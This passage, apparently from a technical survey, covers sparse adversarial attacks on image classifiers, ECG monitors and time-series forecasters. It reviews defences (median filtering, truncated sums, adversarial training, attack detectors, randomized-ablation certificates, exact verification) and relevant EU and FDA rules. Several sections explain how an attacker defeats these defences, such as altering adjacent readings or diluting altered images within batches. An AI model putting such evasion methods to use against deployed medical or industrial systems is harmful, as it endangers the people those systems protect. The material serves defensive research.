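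The main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to road vehicles either, because they were already under their own product rules.

In 2022, the US Congress set security requirements for new medical devices that count as cyber devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes these as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Many AI-enabled devices meet this definition.

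On 3 February 2026, the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, non-binding guidance on how makers should design and label such devices and what security documents they should submit before sale. The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with AI more specifically. According to the National Law Review, the draft lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to these devices.

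Conventional security measures wouldn't stop every attack in this group. The ECG attack added a voltage to the signal before the monitor converted it to numbers, so encrypting the data afterwards would only protect the false reading on its way to the classifier. The US definition of a cyber device also includes an internet connection, which this attack didn't need.

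## Defences and how far they hold

Besides conventional security measures, defences can clean the input, train the model on attacked examples, flag suspected attacks, or prove that changing a given number of points cannot alter the model's output. A fair test of any defence without such a proof needs an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to get around it.

### Removing isolated spikes

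A median filter replaces each reading with the middle value of a short run of readings centred on it. Suppose an attacker raises the third of five cold store readings from 4.1 to 9.0 degrees. The table compares a median over three readings with an average over three. Both leave the first and last readings unchanged, because each has only one neighbour.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
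| After the attack | 4.1 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Median of three | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Average of three | 4.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |

If an attacker changes one reading in a run of three, the median always lies between the other two, so it removes the resulting spike whatever its size. An average spreads the spike over three readings.

This protection is weakest when the true temperature is changing. If the two neighbours are 4.0 and 8.0, an attacker who controls the reading between them can put the median anywhere from 4.0 to 8.0. Two adjacent altered readings also defeat the filter. For example, the series 4.1, 4.2, 9.0, 9.0, 4.1 passes through a median of three unchanged. A median over $2r+1$ readings can withstand $r$ altered ones, so the attacker needs to alter $r+1$ within the same run.

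A longer filter is harder to beat, but it also removes more real events. A median of five deletes any rise lasting only one or two readings, whether an attacker or an open door caused it. With hourly readings, that could hide a fault lasting nearly two hours. The filter also needs the two readings after each one, so it delays hourly readings by two hours.

A 3 × 3 median filter removes a single altered pixel but also erases lines one pixel wide, which can matter in a 32 × 32 image. An attacker who knows about the filter can alter five pixels in the same block of nine and control its median.

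### Discarding extreme terms

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani applied a similar idea inside the classifier, with what they call a truncated inner product. An ordinary linear classifier multiplies each input value by its weight and adds up the products. The truncated version discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest products and adds up the rest. In the made-up example below, $k$ is 1 and a positive total means "normal".

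| Input | Products | Ordinary sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, −0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Fourth value altered | 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −10.0, 0.6, 0.1, −0.1 | −8.8 | 0.6 |
| Fifth value altered | 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, −10.0, 0.1, −0.1 | −9.0 | 0.5 |

The classifier throws away the −10.0, but the attack still does some harm. The −10.0 replaces −0.2 as the smallest product, so −0.2 now counts towards the total.

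This harm has a limit. After an attacker changes $k$ products, each product the classifier keeps is at least as large as the one $k$ places below it in the original order. With $n$ products, the truncated sum therefore can't fall below the sum of the $n-2k$ smallest original products. In the example, that sum leaves out 0.6 and 0.5 and equals 0.5, so no change to one value, however large, can make this classifier err.

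Truncation reduces accuracy when a model relies on a few inputs. In the earlier linear model with weights 0.2, 0.1, 3 and 0.1, the third product would usually be the largest or smallest, so the classifier would discard its most useful input. The method works better for models that rely on many inputs, but these are already harder to attack with a few changes. The limit on the attack's effect also holds only for a linear classifier. A neural network can truncate the sums in its first layer, but its later layers may amplify the remaining error.

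### Training on sparse attacks

The sparse-PGD paper describes two CIFAR-10 networks trained against the attack, which changed up to 120 pixels per image. sAT was trained with ordinary adversarial training, and sTRADES with a variant that rewards correct answers on unaltered images and separately penalizes the network when an attack changes its output.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested both networks against attacks that could change at most 20 pixels. The table gives each network's robust accuracy against the different attacks.

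| Attack | What guides it | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | Gradient | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD0 | Gradient | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD (better version) | Gradient | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | True margin | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | Gradient and true margin | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| GRS and sparse-AutoAttack combined | Both | 31.9% | 56.3% |

sAT withstands gradient attacks on at least 75% of images, so testing it with those attacks alone would overstate its robustness by more than a factor of two.

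The gradients of the sAT and sTRADES networks are misleading. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing a pixel was −0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES, so the pixels that looked most harmful tended to do less harm than others. Training against sparse-PGD rewards a network for making that attack fail, whether the network resists changed pixels or its gradients lead the attack to the wrong ones. The results suggest that both happened.

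Sparse-PGD follows these gradients even when the margin rises, whereas Sparse-RS and GRS check each swap by running the model. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, the robust accuracy of sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%. GRS's 3.4-point advantage over Sparse-RS on sTRADES remains unexplained, since none of the measurements of single changes suggested that the gradient would help there.

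The training still gives real protection. Under GRS with the same budget, the nine networks trained against dense attacks had only 3% to 12% robust accuracy.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images seems moderate, particularly for sTRADES. A network can't be more accurate under attack than on unaltered images, so the results under the weakest attacks imply that sAT classifies at least 78.4% of unaltered images correctly, and sTRADES at least 87.2%. The ordinary ResNet in Hyperparticle's tests reached 92.3%, so by this rough comparison the training lowers accuracy by at most about 14 points for sAT and 5 for sTRADES. Zhuo and colleagues' training on the most sensitive variables, however, slightly raised the accuracy of their fault classifier.

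### Looking for signs of an attack

A detector leaves the model as it is and flags suspicious inputs. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* introduces one for forecasters that accept windows of any length:

1. Split the window into shorter series, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings.
2. Make a forecast from each series.
3. Measure how closely the forecasts agree, using their correlation.
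4. Flag the window if the agreement is below a threshold chosen from clean data.

The detector assumes that an attack tailored to the full window won't affect all the shorter series in the same way. In the main tests, on three forecasters and three energy datasets, it missed 0% to 8.7% of altered windows and wrongly flagged 0% to 7.2% of clean ones. About 30% of the missed windows hadn't made the forecast worse.

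When an attack altered 40% of the time steps, the detector missed 1.0% of the altered windows, compared with 1.9% for the dense version, which could change every reading. The test set had only about 100 windows, so the difference is one window.

This sparse attack was not designed to keep the shorter forecasts in agreement, although the paper presents it as adapted to the detector. The paper also argues that an attacker can't predict how the defender will split the window or which pairs of forecasts they will compare. But the defender fixes these choices in advance, and in one example there are only 63 ways to choose the pairs, so an attacker could look for changes that work against many of the options at once.

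Correlation is also a weak measure of agreement. The forecast series 50, 52, 54 and 60, 62.4, 64.8 are perfectly correlated, because the second is 1.2 times the first. An attack that only scaled or shifted the forecasts could therefore go unnoticed. Measuring the distance between forecasts would catch such changes, and in one test it reduced missed attacks from 6.8% to 1.0%. It still wouldn't catch an attack that moved all the forecasts being compared by the same amount.

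In principle, this detector is well suited to catching attacks that alter a single reading. The altered reading falls in only one of the two interleaved series, so if it has much influence, the two forecasts should disagree. An attacker who can alter two readings could try changing adjacent ones, one in each series. The paper didn't test attacks that alter so few readings.

The extra forecasts also cost money. TimeGPT's standard plan allowed 10,000 requests a month for $99. If each forecast needs four more for the check, the plan covers only 2,000 protected forecasts a month.

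*USAD* tests images in batches instead of one at a time. It measures how widely the network's internal features are spread and how they vary when it adds slight random noise to each image, then compares the results with those for a set of clean images. The threshold limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, which could still mean 72 a day if the detector tested one batch a minute.

In batches of 50 images, the detector caught the sparse-PGD attacks of 10 to 100 pixels mentioned earlier. In a smaller test with a sparse attack on videos, it caught 81.5% of the altered clips and raised no false alarms.

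The researchers also tested an attack designed to evade the detector by lowering its test statistic. The detection rate fell from 100% to 81.8% with batches of ten images, but was 99.8% with batches of 20. This attack was dense, so the results don't show how well the detector would detect a sparse attack designed to evade it.

An attacker can also hide altered images among ordinary ones. In tests with a dense attack, the detector flagged 90.0% of batches when 20 of the 50 images were altered, but only 35.0% when 10 were. With one altered image in 50, the detection rate would probably be close to the false-alarm rate, which is a serious weakness if the attacker needs only one wrong answer.

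Neither detector has therefore been tested against a sparse attack designed to evade it. Such a test matters because BlackTreeS often evaded an autoencoder by keeping its changes small.

### A guarantee from hiding most of the input

A detector or a trained network may fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certificate rules this out for one input and a stated number of changed points. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain certificates by making it unlikely that the classifier sees the altered points at all:

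1. Choose $r$ of the $n$ pixels at random and hide the rest, marking them as missing.
2. Classify what remains, using a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat many times, and output the class that wins the most votes.

Suppose an attacker alters $k$ pixels. If a random choice keeps none of them, the network receives exactly the same input as before and casts the same vote. There are $\binom{n}{r}$ ways to choose the kept pixels, and $\binom{n-k}{r}$ of them avoid all the altered ones. The probability of keeping at least one altered pixel is therefore

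$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{r}}{\binom{n}{r}}.$$

In the worst case, all of these votes were for the correct class and the attacker changes every one. If the correct class originally had a share $p$ of the votes, it still has at least $p - \Delta$. It is certain to win if

$$p - \Delta > 0.5.$$

With 1,000 inputs, of which the classifier keeps 50 and the attacker alters five,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{950}{1000}\cdot\frac{949}{999}\cdot\frac{948}{998}\cdot\frac{947}{997}\cdot\frac{946}{996} \approx 0.23.$$

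The correct class therefore needs more than about 73% of the votes. The guarantee covers any values the attacker chooses, because the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the changes. If the correct class has 90% of the votes, the certificate covers up to nine altered inputs. The limit is 13 even when the vote is unanimous, because if 14 inputs were altered, more than half of the random choices would include at least one of them.

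Keeping fewer pixels reduces $\Delta$ but gives the network less information for classifying the image. The table shows this trade-off. The last column gives the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy with hiding | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Pixels certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
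| Handwritten digits | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against changes to seven pixels lowers accuracy by nearly 15 points. It also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can try every possible choice of pixels, so Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random choices to find the winning class and 10,000 more to estimate its share of the predictions. Each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

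The classifier may resist more changes than the certificate guarantees. On handwritten digits, the Pointwise attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with nine for an ordinary network. Stronger attacks now exist, so the true figure for a typical image is probably between the certified eight and 31.

Levine and Feizi's method marks pixels as missing, which is important to how well it works. A method by Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, so the network couldn't tell which ones were real. In Levine and Feizi's comparison, Lee's method certified predictions on handwritten digits against changes to four pixels, while theirs certified them against changes to eight. On ImageNet, Lee's method certified against changes to one colour value, and theirs against changes to 16 whole pixels.

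The same calculation works for a series of readings, but the classifier has to sample the same kind of unit that the attacker controls. Suppose an attacker controls one channel in a window of 96 time steps and seven channels. If the classifier keeps 50 of the 672 readings at random, the chance that it avoids the false channel is about 0.03%, so there is no useful guarantee. If it keeps two whole channels at random, $\Delta$, the chance that it keeps the false one, is 2/7, and the correct class needs more than 79% of the votes.

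### Tighter limits from the same votes

The 0.5 rule is cautious when the remaining votes are divided among many classes. Levine and Feizi also give a version that compares the winner with the runner-up. In the worst case, the attacker moves votes directly from one to the other, so the condition is

$$p_1 - \Delta > p_2 + \Delta.$$

If the winning class has 70% of the votes, the runner-up has 10%, and 50 of 1,000 inputs are kept, the first rule certifies the prediction against up to four altered inputs and the second against up to six. But the second rule needs reliable estimates for every class at once, which can cancel the gain when there are many classes.

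*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tightens the limit with a more complicated analysis. It also covers systems that output several likely labels, guaranteeing that the correct label stays on the list. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) uses a different classifier, Box-NN. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, Box-NN had higher certified accuracy than randomized ablation for most numbers of altered pixels, but lower accuracy when the attacker could alter very few.

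### Exact checks of small networks

Hiding pixels requires a special classifier, but exact verification works on an ordinary network. It either proves that no change to $k$ pixels can alter the network's classification or finds a change that does.

Calzone, which Shapira and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks large blocks of pixels instead of checking every set of $k$ pixels separately. It chooses the blocks so that every set of $k$ pixels lies inside at least one of them. For example, four pixels numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, and the three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six. If the network's answer stays the same whatever values the pixels in a block take, then changing any pair in that block cannot change the answer.

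Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but each check is harder to pass because more pixels can change at once. When a block fails, Calzone divides it into smaller ones. If a block of only $k$ pixels still fails, Calzone uses an exact solver.

Calzone used about four times as many blocks as the theoretical minimum for four pixels and 8.4 times as many for five. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes and builds them as it needs them. CoVerD verified images 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

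The newest of these tools, FocusBranch, adds a second way to divide the problem by fixing some of the altered pixels and leaving the others free. Deng and colleagues tested small greyscale images, first using σ-zero to look for successful attacks and then running FocusBranch. Their results for 11 networks include a total of 1,058 cases in which a network classified the unaltered image correctly.

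| Pixels altered | Successful attack known | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| 5 | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| 6 | 39% | 35% | 26% |

When up to four pixels can be changed, attack and proof together settle almost every case. With six pixels, more than a quarter of cases remain undecided after the 30-minute limit per case. Deng and colleagues' networks also favoured the defence, because five of the 11 had been trained against sparse attacks.

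These 11 networks have between 384 and 4,504 neurons. On a network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine images safe against three altered pixels, in about 13 minutes each. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it proved four of the five images with no known attack safe. Networks for ImageNet are much larger, and their images have 64 times as many pixels as the digit images, so exact proofs are not yet feasible for many of the models that sparse attacks target.

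### Protecting a forecast

A forecast has no correct class to defend, so a guarantee has to limit how far the forecast can move. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* does this with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the readings many times and averages the forecasts. Let $G(\mathbf{r})$ be the probability that the smoothed forecasts all fall at or below chosen values $\mathbf{r}$, and let $G_\delta(\mathbf{r})$ be the same probability after an attack. The paper proves that

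$$|G(\mathbf{r}) - G_\delta(\mathbf{r})| \leq \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of channels, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\|\delta\|$ is the L2 size of the attack.

This guarantee depends on the size of the changes, so it doesn't certify even one reading against arbitrary values. With ten channels, moving one reading by about a third of $\sigma$ already raises the limit to 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A standard calculation from the overlap of two bell curves gives a tighter limit of 0.13 for that change, but this rises to 0.68 for a change of $2\sigma$. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but hide more of the real signal.

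Another defence in the paper trains a forecaster against a second model that learns to attack a few channels at a time. Training alternates between the two models. During training, the defender has to guess how many channels a real attacker would alter.

The researchers compared both defences with adding noise during training. The table shows the forecasting error (lower is better) on electricity data with ten channels, under the attack that picks its channels at random using learned probabilities.

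| Budget (channels) | No defence | Noise in training | Smoothing | Trained against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

All three defences reduced the error when there was no attack but increased it when the attacker could change only one channel. Training against an attacker helped most with budgets of five or more channels, although a defence against very sparse attacks needs to work for smaller budgets. The random choice of channels may explain some of the unevenness in these results.

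The same training worked better on road traffic data under the basic attack, which selects the channels with the largest changes. The error stayed between 0.169 and 0.197 at every budget, while the undefended model's error rose to 0.464. With smoothing, the error ended at 0.424, only a little better than with no defence. In these experiments, the researchers scaled the noise to each reading instead of using the same $\sigma$ throughout, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the version they tested.
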